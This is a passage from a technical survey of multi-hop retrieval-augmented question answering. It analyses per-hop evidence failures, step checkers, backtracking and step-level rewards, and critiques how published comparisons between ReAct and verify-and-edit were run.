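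The appendix also gives percentages by question length, from which we can calculate each system's error count. Errors fell only on two-hop questions, from 267 to 226 with MiniLM and from 273 to 254 with Qwen3. On three- and four-hop questions, they rose from 284 to 307 with MiniLM and from 304 to 318 with Qwen3. This is surprising, because a list of open sub-questions should help most when there are many to track. The list did reduce missing-evidence failures at every length, but on longer questions other errors increased by more.

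The best evidence for the list comes from 2WikiMultiHopQA, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 74.3% with MiniLM and from 55.2% to 68.3% with Qwen3, even though the system read about the same amount of text or slightly less. On HotpotQA with MiniLM, accuracy rose only from 78.6% to 79.8%. It isn't clear that the list needs constant updating. On MuSiQue, a list that the model wrote once and never revised scored 48.3%, compared with 50.2% for the updated list, and that difference is smaller than the discrepancy between the two totals.

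### Is the needed fact available at each hop?

Mo and colleagues looked at individual hops instead of final answers. In their system, GPT-4.1-mini writes a sub-question and BM25 returns three passages, which are added to those already retrieved. For each of MuSiQue's own sub-questions, an LLM judge that did not see the expected answer decided whether everything retrieved up to that hop was enough to answer it. In one example from the judge's prompt, the question is where Trey Parker was born and the passage names him only as a creator of *South Park*, so the correct verdict is no.

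| Hop | Number judged | Needed fact available (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2,417 | 68.5 |
| Second | 2,417 | 43.7 |
| Third | 1,165 | 30.7 |
| Fourth | 405 | 18.5 |
| All | 6,404 | 49.1 |

The simple model of accumulating errors predicts 46.9%, 32.1% and 22.0% for the later hops, based on the first hop alone. The actual decline is slightly steeper.

Judging every hop this way is slow, so Mo and colleagues trained a small classifier to imitate the judge, which agreed with it on 79.4% of hops. Final accuracy was 68.7% on questions where the classifier flagged no hop as lacking its fact. Accuracy fell to 52.9%, 44.9% and 38.8% with one, two and three flagged hops, and to 8.5% with four, though only 47 questions had four. Question length accounts for some of the drop, because only a four-hop question can have four flagged hops.

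The scores in the middle are surprisingly high, since a system that lacked the facts for two hops should not be right 45% of the time. Some flags were wrong, and sometimes the model must have known the answer or found another way to it. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested how often a correct answer really depends on each gold passage. They gave three recent models the paragraphs for 790 MuSiQue questions, then removed one gold passage at a time. On average, about 73% of previously correct answers stayed correct. Removing a similar amount of other text hardly changed the scores, so the gold passages did matter, but less often than the dataset implies.

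This also complicates the count of missing-evidence failures, because a gold passage may be missing when the answer is wrong for some other reason.

### How often does a gold passage lack its fact?

Mo and colleagues divide the hops into three groups. In 30.7%, the system did not retrieve the gold passage, which they count as a retrieval failure. In 27.3%, it had the passage but the judge could not find the fact, an extraction failure that they also call the fact-grounding gap. In the other 42.0%, the fact was present. On these figures, the gap makes up 47% of failed hops, so even a perfect retriever would leave nearly half of the failures in place. The name "extraction failure" is a little misleading, since the judge assesses the passages and not how well the model reads them.

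The 47% depends heavily on what counts as having the gold passage. Mo and colleagues also give counts under a stricter criterion that considers each hop's own retrieval:

| | Headline criterion | Stricter criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Hops with the gold passage | 4,439 | 3,275 |
| Of these, hops with the fact available | 2,690 | 2,677 |
| Extraction failures | 1,749 (27.3% of hops) | 598 (9.3% of hops) |
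| Hops without the gold passage | 1,962 | 3,129 |

The headline criterion includes 1,164 hops that the stricter one excludes, and the judge found the needed fact for only 13 of them. Among hops that meet the stricter criterion, it found the fact for 82%. This difference is hard to explain if the extra hops had the right passage at the time. Perhaps the headline count includes passages that the system retrieved only after the point at which the judge assessed the hop, which would mean that the fact was missing because retrieval was late, not because the passage lacked it.

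The headline retrieval failures also include about 455 hops where the judge did find the fact, in some other passage. If we count only the hops where the fact was unavailable, the share of extraction failures under the stricter criterion is

598 ÷ 3,259 ≈ 18%

Mo and colleagues write that extraction failures stay near 9% at every hop, a figure that fits only the stricter criterion. The rest of the unavailable facts, about 82%, were on hops where the retriever had not returned the gold passage.

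#### Bad passages or a strict judge?

When Trivedi and colleagues chose the single-hop questions for MuSiQue, they discarded those whose answer did not appear in the passage. But a passage can contain the answer without stating the relation the question asks about, so a gold passage can lack the fact needed to answer the question. T-REx, one of the source datasets, automatically matches Wikidata facts to Wikipedia sentences. *FactNet* (2026) notes that this sometimes produces false matches in sentences that mention several entities.

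But such mistakes seem too rare to explain the judge's verdicts. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) cites a test in which 97.8% of the T-REx matches were correct. For *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), one author checked 200 sets of gold passages from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. All contained the words of the answer, and only eight (4%) failed to support it. Mo and colleagues' judge found no fact in 18% of the gold passages, even under the stricter criterion.

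The judge's errors probably account for much of the difference. Mo and colleagues had 200 of its verdicts checked by hand, 100 of each kind, and the human disagreed with 16. In 12 of those, the judge had missed a fact that the human found. At that rate, about 390 of its 3,259 negative verdicts would be wrong. The judge is most likely to make this error when the gold passage is present, since otherwise there is usually no fact to miss. If all 390 errors were in such cases, the 598 extraction failures would drop to about 210, or 6% of the retrieved gold passages, close to the 4% from the hand check.

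The wording of the sub-questions may also mislead the judge. MuSiQue stores 2,304 of the 6,404 sub-questions in a shorthand such as "Green >> performer", which GPT-4.1-mini turned into "Who is the performer of Green?" Several albums have that title, and the judge doesn't see the full question, which might make clear which album is meant. Tallying the shorthand sub-questions separately would show how much this matters.

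Human scores offer a further check. MuSiQue questions have 2.65 hops on average. If gold passages lacked their facts independently of one another, the share of questions with every fact present would be about

- 27% if 39% of gold passages lack their fact (the headline criterion)
- 59% if 18% do (the stricter criterion)
- 84% if 6% do (after allowing for the judge's errors)

In Trivedi and colleagues' test, people who answered MuSiQue questions from the supplied paragraphs scored 78.0 F1. The headline figure is very hard to reconcile with that score, even though F1 does not measure the share of questions that are answerable and people can guess.

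Mo and colleagues support their explanation with two more findings. For 97.7% of the extraction failures on MuSiQue, they found no other passage in the collection that stated the fact. When they replaced BM25 with Contriever, a retriever that compares meanings, 77% of BM25's extraction failures recurred on hops where both had found the gold passage. This suggests that the choice of retriever is not the cause. But the sub-questions and the judge also stayed the same, so a judge that makes consistent errors would produce the same pattern.

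### What searching again can fix

Mo and colleagues tried two ways of improving the evidence. One rephrases the sub-question and adds three more passages. The other, reranking, fetches 20 candidates, has a second model compare each with the sub-question, and keeps the best three. They applied each method either at every hop or only at the hops that the classifier flagged:

| Dataset and method | No change (%) | Every hop (%) | Flagged hops only (%) |
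|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, rephrased search | 51.9 | 54.6 | 55.6 |
| MuSiQue, reranking | 51.8 | 60.9 | 60.3 |
| HotpotQA, rephrased search | 48.1 | 57.1 | 53.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, rephrased search | 78.8 | 78.7 | 78.9 |

Searching again only at flagged hops halved the number of extra searches on MuSiQue with little or no loss of accuracy. On three-hop questions, rephrasing at flagged hops raised accuracy by 2.1 points, while rephrasing at every hop lowered it by 2.1. Mo and colleagues suggest that unnecessary passages mislead the model at later steps. On HotpotQA, which has two-hop questions, searching again at every hop improved accuracy more than searching again only at flagged hops.

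The gains came from retrieval failures, the hops where the gold passage had been missing. Accuracy on these hops rose by 8.6 points with rephrasing and 25.3 with reranking, while accuracy on extraction failures fell by 0.5 points. This supports the distinction between the two kinds of failure, regardless of how common each is. The results are consistent with a passage lacking the needed fact, but also with the system being able to find the passage later anyway.

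Reranking did much better than rephrasing, which suggests that the original query was often good enough but the retriever ranked the right passage too low. This makes it harder to distinguish passages that no query can find from passages that were never searched for. For example, a passage that ranks eleventh for every query will be missed if the retriever returns five results but found if it returns twenty. In such cases the retriever is at fault, though adding a reranker may be enough to fix the problem.

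### Passages that the system finds but does not use

Even a passage that states the fact can go to waste. *DetouR* (2026) separates two conditions for complete evidence:

share of questions with complete evidence = coverage × retention

Coverage is the share of questions for which the search returned every gold passage. Retention is the share of those questions for which every gold passage also reached the model that writes the answer. If coverage is 80% and retention is 90%, the model has complete evidence for only 72% of questions. A score for the retriever alone would not reveal the other 8% of questions, for which the search found all the evidence but some of it never reached the model.

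Some agents miss evidence because they don't open the passages their search finds. Roh and Han (2026), in *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, tested agents with one tool that returns short search snippets and another that opens the full passage. GPT-5-mini, set to minimal reasoning, answered 617 MuSiQue questions without opening any passage and got 22.5% of them right. When a program rejected such answers and told the model to read a passage first, accuracy on these questions rose to 37.4%. On similar groups of questions, accuracy rose by 14.9 points on HotpotQA and 19.9 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Just inserting the same text into the context produced less than half of the improvement, so part of the benefit may have come from making the agent continue.

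### What this means for ReAct-style systems

Any of the three problems could have caused the useless searches behind 23% of the original ReAct's failures. Its search tool showed only the start of a page, so it could find the right page and still miss the fact. ReAct also records its open sub-questions only in its thoughts, so if it moves on to the wrong person, as with Nell, nothing in the format brings it back to the earlier sub-question.

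A written list is a cheap remedy for that, although on MuSiQue it nearly doubled the cost per question, from $0.0034 to $0.0064. Independent evidence also suggests that covering every hop matters. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) groups scientific multi-hop questions by how many hops the system's snippets and partial answers touched on. When the retrieved text supported few of the system's statements, accuracy was 30.6% with low coverage of the hops and 66.7% with high coverage. When support was strong, accuracy was 66.5% and 85.9%, respectively. Coverage may not cause all of the difference, because easy questions may be easier both to cover and to answer.

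Wei and colleagues' system often closes a sub-question before it has enough evidence. Before closing one, a ReAct-style agent could run a check like Mo and colleagues' classifier, which predicts whether retrieved passages contain the needed fact. If the fact seemed to be missing, the agent could search again, rerank the passages or report the gap. The classifier would make many mistakes, since its predictions differ from the judge's on a fifth of hops and the judge is itself too strict. Neither of the two main studies tested this combination.

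The studies seem to disagree about the main bottleneck. Wei and colleagues find that most of A-RAG's wrong answers lack a gold passage, while Mo and colleagues argue that nearly half of failed hops would remain even with perfect retrieval. Much of the disagreement disappears under the stricter criterion, which puts about four-fifths of the unavailable facts on hops where the gold passage was missing. (The units still differ, because Wei and colleagues count wrong answers and Mo and colleagues count hops, including hops in questions that the system got right.)

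The North Star example calls for a better query, whereas the gains from reranking suggest that many queries were good enough but the ranking needed improvement. Adding a reranker to A-RAG while keeping its queries fixed would help separate the two causes. Missing passages that the reranker recovered would be the retriever's fault, while those that appeared only when the list changed the queries would be due to search drift.

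## Can a system notice a wrong intermediate answer and recover?

A better query can't help once a system has stopped searching. When A-RAG settled on William Cooper Nell in the question about *The North Star*, nothing in the run indicated that Nell was wrong.

A process that only moves forward makes such mistakes hard to undo. Each new step builds on the earlier ones, so if the first names the wrong person, the next are likely to be about that person too. Repeating the search doesn't help, because a retriever normally returns the same passages for the same query. To recover, the system has to notice the mistake and then do something different. In the simple model of how errors add up, the recovery rate r is therefore roughly

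r = chance of noticing a mistake × chance of repairing it once noticed

Verify-and-edit looks for mistakes only after the chain is complete, and only when the sampled chains disagree.

### A separate checker for every step

*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) uses a second model to check each step as soon as the first model, the generator, writes it. Each step takes one fact from one passage, draws one conclusion from earlier steps, or gives the final answer. The checker reads the question, the passages and the steps so far, then returns an error type (such as "contradictory"), a reason, and an instruction for the next step. After an error, the generator can try again up to three times.

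The checker is a version of Qwen3-8B trained on 11,515 labelled steps. Most of these contained an error that a larger model had planted, so the correct label was known. One test question was whether Missisa Lake and Lake Eden are in the same country. The generator wrote that Lake Eden is in New York, because one passage describes a place there called Eden. The generator accepted this step when it checked its own work, but the trained checker pointed to another passage, which places Lake Eden in Canada, where Missisa Lake is too.

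Kwon and colleagues tested 1,000 questions from each of the three standard datasets. Each question came with ten passages, including all the gold ones, and an LLM judge scored the answers.

| Generator | No checking (%) | Generator checks itself (%) | SAFE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8 | 74.9 | 85.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80.7 | 75.1 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 | 74.3 | 85.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.6 | 77.5 | 84.2 |
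| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 74.1 | 84.3 |
| Mean | 76.7 | 75.2 | 85.1 |

The large mean gain of 8.4 points may not all come from catching errors. After a correct step, the checker also supplies an instruction for the next one, so it partly acts as a planner. The five generators' scores ranged over 14 points without checking, but were within 1.6 points of one another with SAFE. This suggests the checker was guiding much of the reasoning. Testing a version that could only accept or reject steps would show how much the guidance contributed.

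The test also doesn't cover cases where evidence is missing. In open search, a checker could detect that no passage supports a claim about who made Lost Gravity, but the system would still have to find the right passage.

SAFE needed fewer than 15 model calls per question on average. Rereading the passages at every call would mean processing about 48,000 input tokens per question. Kwon and colleagues cut that by 89%, to about 5,300, by storing the results of earlier processing.

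### When the model checks itself

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes did worse after reviewing it. This kind of review adds no new evidence, so a model that repeats the same false fact in every sample will probably leave it uncorrected.

In Kwon and colleagues' more recent test, self-checking lowered accuracy for four of the five models, by 2.9 to 5.6 points. Only Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest without checking, improved. The models had all the gold passages, so their errors came from misjudging the steps rather than from missing evidence. One question asks for the population in 1900 of the second-largest city in a certain state, which turns out to be Arizona. The passages name Tucson as that city and give its population as 7,531. The generator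 misread them and named Phoenix. When it checked its own work, it confirmed Phoenix and later decided to look for the figure in outside sources. It had no outside sources, and it answered 10,611.

Self-checking raised the mean exact-match score from 48.9% to 52.4%, even though judged accuracy fell slightly. It probably brought the wording of some answers closer to the reference without making more of them right. The small drop in judged accuracy is more believable than the exact-match gain, because LLM judges' verdicts match people's much more closely than exact match does.

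None of these models has more than 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for large reasoning models. The reasoning models that von Recum and colleagues tested usually recovered from inserted mistakes, though not on multi-hop questions.

### Going back to an earlier step

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ReAgent*, built a system that returns to an earlier state when it finds a contradiction. GPT-4o plays several roles, including one that splits up the question, one that searches, and one that compares new facts with those already accepted. The system saves its set of accepted facts, F, as it goes. If the current set implies both a statement and its opposite, the system restores an earlier one:

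Fₜ → Fₖ, where k < t

At first, only the role that found the conflict rolls back to an earlier state. If the conflict remains, a supervisor role looks for the smallest group of facts that can't all be true, and can roll back every role.

One HotpotQA question asks for the fight song of the university whose main campus is in Lawrence, Kansas. ReAgent's searches returned two candidates, "I'm a Jayhawk" and "Kansas Song". ReAgent went back, compared the sources and chose "Kansas Song", the expected answer, because the source for that song called it official. OpenAI's o3 gave the better-known "I'm a Jayhawk".

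ReAgent could correct itself here only because it had found both songs. A wrong bridge entity often leads to no contradiction, and then nothing triggers backtracking.

ReAgent averaged 57.1% exact match on 1,000 questions from each standard dataset, compared with 56.1% for o3 and 54.4% for KAG, the best of the other GPT-4o systems. ReAgent's lead came from HotpotQA. On MuSiQue, where longer chains produce more errors to correct, it scored 37.1%, below o3's 44.2%.

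With backtracking turned off, ReAgent's HotpotQA score fell from 63.0% to 38.1%, but we can't tell how much of the drop came from losing backtracking, because that version may also have lacked ReAgent's searches and sub-questions. Its score was the same as plain GPT-4o's in the main comparison. DeepSeek-V3 likewise scored 35.2% both on its own and in ReAgent without backtracking.

#### A cleaner test of backtracking

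In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing via Critic-Guided Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) present CARE, a system that answers MQuAKE questions in which some facts have been deliberately changed. In one, the World Indoor Soccer League is associated with baseball, baseball comes from the United Kingdom, and the official language of the United Kingdom is Italian. CARE first gave the language as Greek. A critic model then read the whole chain and identified the third hop as wrong, so CARE replaced Greek with the next candidate, Italian. CARE can backtrack like this at most twice. The paper also tests a version of CARE with only the component that triggers backtracking removed.

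With Llama 3 8B, the critic raised accuracy from 66.0% to 74.5% on 2,002 questions, and from 90.2% to 93.0% on 429 harder ones. CARE chooses from a short list of stored facts, so when the critic rejects one, the right fact is often already on the list. A system that searches Wikipedia would have to find it first.

On the harder questions, CARE took 30.0 seconds and used about 7,000 tokens per question. KEDKG, an earlier method that never goes back to earlier steps, took 13.8 seconds and used 1,300 tokens. CARE's accuracy was 94.2%, against 65.5% for KEDKG, but most of that lead came from cleaning up the stored facts. Without the cleaning step, CARE scored 63.4% even with the critic. The critic used about a third of CARE's tokens.

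### Training with a reward for each step

Checking and backtracking add computation to every answer. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) does the extra work during training instead, so the finished model can answer without a checker. Search-R1's training can reinforce wrong steps that happen to lead to a correct answer. To avoid this, PRO-Step adds an 8-billion-parameter judge model that checks whether each step is logical and supported by the retrieved text.

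During training, the model tries several possible next steps from the same point. Each step gets a value

V = Q + 0.3 × j

where Q mainly reflects the quality of the answers that the step led to, and j is 1 if the judge approves the step and 0 if it does not. Training makes the higher-valued step more likely and the lower-valued one less likely. Kim and colleagues used 15,877 such pairs, which they got by exploring possible steps for 5,000 questions.

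The table gives exact-match scores for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The last two rows, which come from counts in the paper, show how often a later search found the gold passage after the first had missed it.

| | HotpotQA (%) | 2WikiMultiHopQA (%) | MuSiQue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 37.9 | 34.9 | 13.0 |
| PRO-Step, trained without the judge | 36.8 | 41.4 | 12.3 |
| PRO-Step | 38.7 | 44.1 | 12.5 |
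| Later search found the passage, Search-R1 | 40 | 48 | 27 |
| Later search found the passage, PRO-Step | 27 | 38 | 21 |

Across five datasets, the judge raised the average from 32.7% to 34.5%. It added 2.7 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA but only 0.2 on MuSiQue, even though step-by-step rewards should matter most for long chains.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that PRO-Step recovers better from a failed first search. When a later search found the gold passage, PRO-Step answered 52.8% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions correctly, compared with 47.4% for Search-R1. However, the two systems recovered on different questions, and PRO-Step found the missing passage less often on all three datasets (last two rows of the table). On 2WikiMultiHopQA, its lead was larger (12.1 points) when the first search succeeded. PRO-Step seems to have learned to answer better in general rather than to recover more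 often.

Its correct answers also came from better reasoning. The share that followed at least one flawed step was 40.3% without the judge in training and 26.8% with it. This may overstate the improvement, because the same model and criteria were used to label the judge's training data and to identify flawed steps.

In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, the correct chain leads from NBC to CBS and then to a date. ReasonRAG, an earlier method that also rewards individual steps, searched for NBC when it needed CBS. It repeated that useless search four times and then made up an answer. PRO-Step moved on to CBS and completed the chain. Kim and colleagues describe the judge as checking the steps in this example, whereas the scores in the table come from the trained model without the judge. The example shows what the judge can catch, but not necessarily what the model learned.

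#### When feedback made poor training data

Kim and colleagues also tried using the judge's criticism to produce more training data. For 1,456 questions that the model had answered wrongly, they put the criticism into the prompt and had the original Qwen model continue from the last sound step. Adding these new attempts to the training data cut the average score from 34.5% to 23.8%.

They attribute the failure to the new attempts, which were full of comments about the feedback. The model learned to write as though someone had just criticised its work, but it receives no criticism when it answers a new question. We can learn little from this failure about feedback given at the time of answering, which SAFE's generator receives.

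### Is it better to check early?

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured how the timing of a check affects error detection. Their setting is related to multi-hop question answering but is not an example of it. Four language-model agents work in sequence to produce a financial report. The first extracts figures from company filings, the second calculates changes and ratios, the third writes the report and the fourth reviews it. Only the first agent sees the filings. Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures in its output and tried to detect the errors after each stage.

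| Checker | Stage 1 (%) | Stage 2 (%) | Stage 3 (%) | Stage 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without the correct figures | 72.0 | 60.4 | 53.2 | 50.9 |
| Program with the correct figures | 91.9 | 73.1 | 65.0 | 67.1 |
| At least one of the two | 97.7 | 84.4 | 76.3 | 76.3 |

The paper says every inserted error was detectable at the first stage, although its table gives 97.7%. By the last stage, nearly a quarter escaped both checkers. One false cost figure became a growth rate and then part of a sentence about rising costs, which is much harder to compare with a source. Some of the decline in detection may be harmless, because a checker can't detect a false figure that is no longer in the text. In a second experiment without checks, about 40% of the false figures had disappeared by the final report.

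That experiment compared checking at different times. With no check, 60.7% of the false figures reached the final report. A check at the end lowered this only to 58.4%, while checks after every agent lowered it to 16.2%. The comparison exaggerates the effect of timing, since the check at the end could report errors but not correct them. Still, the first check alone caught 75.4% of the errors, and later checks raised the total only to 76.9%.

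A multi-hop system should lose less information between steps if it keeps its evidence. ReAct, for example, still has the page that named Mack Rides in its context when it writes its final answer. Correcting a wrong bridge entity before the next search uses it is a better reason to check early than preventing information loss.

### What false alarms cost

A checker can also reject a step that was right. Let a be the system's accuracy without checking. The checker flags a wrong chain with probability d, and the system then repairs it with probability p. It flags a right chain with probability f, and the system then spoils it with probability s. The effect on accuracy is

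change = (1 − a) × d × p − a × f × s

The more accurate a system already is, the smaller the share of correct chains that checking can spoil before it does more harm than good. Suppose the checker flags 80% of wrong chains and the system repairs 60% of those. If half of the chains were right, checking helps as long as false alarms spoil fewer than 48% of them. If 90% were right, the limit is about 5%. This may be why self-checking helped only the weakest of Kwon and colleagues' models, and why verify-and-edit lost accuracy when a higher threshold made it edit chains that were mostly correct.

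Checking every step makes a false alarm more likely. If a checker has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each correct step, independently of the others, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 23% of correct five-step chains (1 − 0.95⁵).

Self-checking lowered Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy from 80.7% to 75.1%. It must therefore have turned at least 7% of the model's right answers into wrong ones, and more if it also corrected any wrong answers.

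CARE's critic did much better. Of the chains it flagged, 82.9% were wrong, and CARE repaired 63.5% of the wrong ones. That is about 53 repairs and 17 false alarms per 100 flagged chains, so the critic would correct more answers than it spoiled even if every false alarm spoiled a right answer. Since it raised accuracy by 8.5 points, it probably flagged between 16% and 24% of all chains. The false alarms would then have affected about 4% to 6% of the chains that were right. The critic was less reliable on four-hop questions, where 78.0% of its flags were correct and CARE repaired 58.3% of the detected errors.

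Singh and Pawar report only one false alarm in 266 interventions, but their checker already had the correct figures. In about a third of the cases it caught, the false figure was removed but not replaced with the correct one.

It may be easier to make false alarms less harmful than to make them rarer. CARE discards a flagged fact before it tries another, so a false alarm rules out the right answer. If a system instead kept the flagged fact until it found evidence against it, a false alarm would often only add the time of an extra search.

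## How fair are the published comparisons, and what can the scores hide?

The best-known comparison between verify-and-edit and ReAct is a single figure. Zhao and colleagues report that verify-and-edit's gain on HotpotQA was 3.8 times ReAct's. They measured both gains from self-consistency, the vote over several chains of thought:

verify-and-edit: 37.7 − 31.2 = 6.5 points

ReAct: 35.1 − 33.4 = 1.7 points

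6.5 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 3.8

The arithmetic is right, but the two gains come from very different experiments. The 1.7-point gain is for the combination that starts with ReAct and falls back on a vote. ReAct alone scored 6.0 points below the vote.

| | Verify-and-edit | ReAct combination |
|---|---|---|
| Model | text-davinci-003 | PaLM-540B |
| Questions | A selected subset of HotpotQA | The entire dataset, according to Zhao and colleagues |
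| Search tool | Google | Wikipedia pages, found by name |
| Chains in the vote | 5 | 21 |

Zhao and colleagues disclose the first two differences, that they could not use PaLM, which was not open-source, and that they tested a sample of the questions. They compare gains rather than raw scores to compensate.

Comparing gains is fair only if the two starting points are equivalent, and these were not. The vote over 21 chains scored 4.0 points higher than a single chain of thought, while the vote over five chains scored 0.6 points lower. The ReAct combination therefore had a harder baseline to beat. Measured from a single chain, the two gains are almost the same. Other reasonable choices change the ratio too:

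| Comparison | Verify-and-edit's gain | ReAct combination's gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 6.5 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| Verify-and-edit with Wikipedia search | 4.5 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Both measured from a single chain | 5.9 | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| Verify-and-edit with ChatGPT | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| FEVER instead of HotpotQA | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| FEVER, with the ReAct combination that starts with the vote | 1.9 | 4.2 | 0.5 |

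The ChatGPT row uses the six-example results that Li and colleagues published with Chain-of-Knowledge. They took ReAct's scores from the PaLM experiment. In the text, they compare Chain-of-Knowledge's gain of 2.0 points with a ReAct gain of 0.8, although their table also lists the better ReAct combination, which gained 1.7.

Every row still compares two different models, so none of these ratios is the correct one. Because the ratio can range from 0.5 to 3.8, it doesn't show which method is better.

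### How much could be chance?

The verify-and-edit paper describes 250 HotpotQA questions, but its scores fit 308. For example, it reports a score of 37.7%, which matches 116 correct answers out of 308 but no whole number out of 250. A follow-up by Li and colleagues, whose group overlaps with Zhao's, also lists 308 HotpotQA questions, so 308 is almost certainly right.

On 308 questions, the gain of 6.5 points is 20 questions. The standard error of the higher score is

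√(0.377 × 0.623 ÷ 308) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 points

and that of the lower score is 2.6 points. If the scores came from two separate samples, the standard error of their difference would be about 3.8 points. The gain would then be 1.7 standard errors, slightly less than the two that researchers usually want to see.

This calculation is too pessimistic, because both methods answered the same questions. If a question is easy, both will probably get it right, and it tells us nothing about which is better. A paired test looks only at the questions on which the methods differ. Let f be the number of wrong answers that editing fixed and b the number of right answers that it broke. McNemar's test uses

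z = (f − b) ÷ √(f + b)

and a value of about 2 or more is unlikely to be chance. The published scores give only the difference, f − b = 20. If editing fixed 30 answers and broke 10, z is 3.2. If it fixed 60 and broke 40, z is only 2.0. The gain over self-consistency is probably real, since the method leaves many answers alone and so can't break them. Its size is much less certain. With 30 fixed and 10 broken, the 95% interval runs from about 2.5 to 10.5 points.

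No paired test can compare verify-and-edit with the PaLM results in this way, because the two experiments used different questions.

### Questions chosen because a model failed them

Ye and Durrett built the HotpotQA subset from equal numbers of questions that text-davinci-001 had answered correctly and incorrectly when given the paragraphs. They did this to make the set challenging, which implies that the model got more than half of the original questions right. The subset therefore overrepresents questions that are hard to answer from supplied text. It is unclear whether these are also hard to answer from memory, so we can't say how the selection affected text-davinci-003's closed-book scores.

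The selection for FEVER is more worrying, because Zhao and colleagues based it on one of the methods they were comparing. They ran chain-of-thought on 3,000 claims, then sampled 500 it had answered correctly and 500 it had answered incorrectly. This is why chain-of-thought scores exactly 50.0% in their table.

Such a selection can make an equally good method look better. Suppose that chain-of-thought gets 70% of all claims right. A second method also gets 70% right but makes some different mistakes. It succeeds on 90% of the claims that chain-of-thought got right and on 23% of the others. On a balanced sample, chain-of-thought scores 50% and the second method scores

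0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.23 ≈ 0.57

The seven-point lead comes entirely from the selection. On FEVER, verify-and-edit gains 1.3 to 1.9 points over self-consistency, a variant of chain-of-thought that probably shares some of its disadvantage. The selection could explain gains this small.

### The same model and the same retriever

*Search-in-the-Chain* (2023) comes closest to testing all three methods fairly. It runs them with gpt-3.5-turbo and gives every search method the same modern retriever. The paper's own method has the model write a full chain of sub-questions and answers, then checks each answer against retrieved text. After a correction, the model writes a new chain from that point on.

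*Reasoning Court* (Wu and Cardie, 2025) compares most of the same methods on two newer models but leaves out verify-and-edit. In the paper's own method, two ReAct agents work on the question separately. A judge model then reads everything both agents wrote and retrieved, and either picks the better-supported answer or writes a new one.

The table gives the HotpotQA scores. In the first column, an answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer, which is more lenient than the exact match used in the other two.

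| Method | GPT-3.5 (%) | GPT-4o-mini (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 31.95 | 28.4 | 34.0 |
| Chain-of-thought | 35.04 | 34.4 | 36.0 |
| Self-consistency | 36.85 | 38.0 | 44.0 |
| ReAct | – | 36.2 | 37.0 |
| Self-consistency, with ReAct as fallback | – | 38.2 | 42.0 |
| ReAct, with self-consistency as fallback | 43.15 | 40.6 | 44.0 |
| Verify-and-edit | 44.03 | – | – |
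| The paper's own method | 56.91 | 42.2 | 48.0 |

With GPT-3.5, verify-and-edit gained 7.2 points over self-consistency and the ReAct combination gained 6.3, a ratio of 1.1 instead of 3.8. The test covered the full development set, which has 7,405 questions according to *SEARCH-R* (2026), so verify-and-edit's lead of 0.88 points is about 65 questions. That is roughly one standard error if we treat the scores as independent. The lead was 0.08 points on MuSiQue, or two questions, and 0.47 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, or about six. On this evidence the two methods are equally accurate.

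ReAct and verify-and-edit make different mistakes. *Search-in-the-Chain* also counts how often a search misled the model on questions it could answer correctly without one. On HotpotQA this happened 17.7% of the time with ReAct and 9.8% with verify-and-edit. One likely reason is that verify-and-edit does not search when the sampled chains agree. If the ReAct figure refers to the same combination as the main table, ReAct must have offset these errors by correcting more wrong answers.

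Wu and Cardie's results are similar to the original PaLM results. Self-consistency again beats a single chain, and the combination that starts with ReAct is again the better of the two. ReAct now scores higher than chain-of-thought, but by only 1.8 and 1.0 points. The standard error of a single score is about 2 points for GPT-4o-mini (500 questions) and 5 points for Claude (100 questions), so these small differences are no real evidence of a change from the PaLM results.

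#### Advantages that remain

A comparison may be unfair even when both methods use the same model. On MuSiQue, GPT-4o-mini scored 30.4% with ReAct and 8.6% with chain-of-thought. Wu and Cardie let the ReAct agents open any of the 20 paragraphs that come with each question, while with chain-of-thought the model had to answer from memory. Access to the paragraphs probably explains most of the gap.

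The compared methods may also use different prompts. On FEVER, Reasoning Court scored 74.0% and ReAct 64.8%, but Reasoning Court's agents had an improved prompt that raised their score to 70.0% without the judge. More than half of the lead therefore came from the prompt. With the original prompt, adding the judge raised the score by only 0.8 points.

Wu and Cardie also left Llama out of the main comparison because it could not follow the ReAct format. Llama 3.1 8B scored 14.0% on HotpotQA with ReAct and 0.0% on MuSiQue. They disclose this, but their table therefore covers only models that can use ReAct.

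In both papers, the new method scores highest. This is common, and may be partly because researchers put more effort into refining their own prompts than those of rival methods. *Search-in-the-Chain* uses both verify-and-edit and ReAct as baselines, so its comparison of those two is more trustworthy than its comparison of either with its own method.

Some recent papers still copy baseline scores from elsewhere. Sun and Kazakov (2025), in *KGEIR*, do so for their main table. KGEIR builds a graph of facts from retrieved text and searches again for whatever is missing. A separate test in the paper is better controlled. It gives one model, Gemma 3 27B, the results of the same retrieval step, then varies only how it reasons. Chain-of-thought averaged 48.1% over the three standard datasets and direct answering 48.5%. Written reasoning helped by about two points on MuSiQue and HotpotQA and hurt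 by five on 2WikiMultiHopQA. (The paper's text calls the overall result a modest gain, but it is a small loss.)

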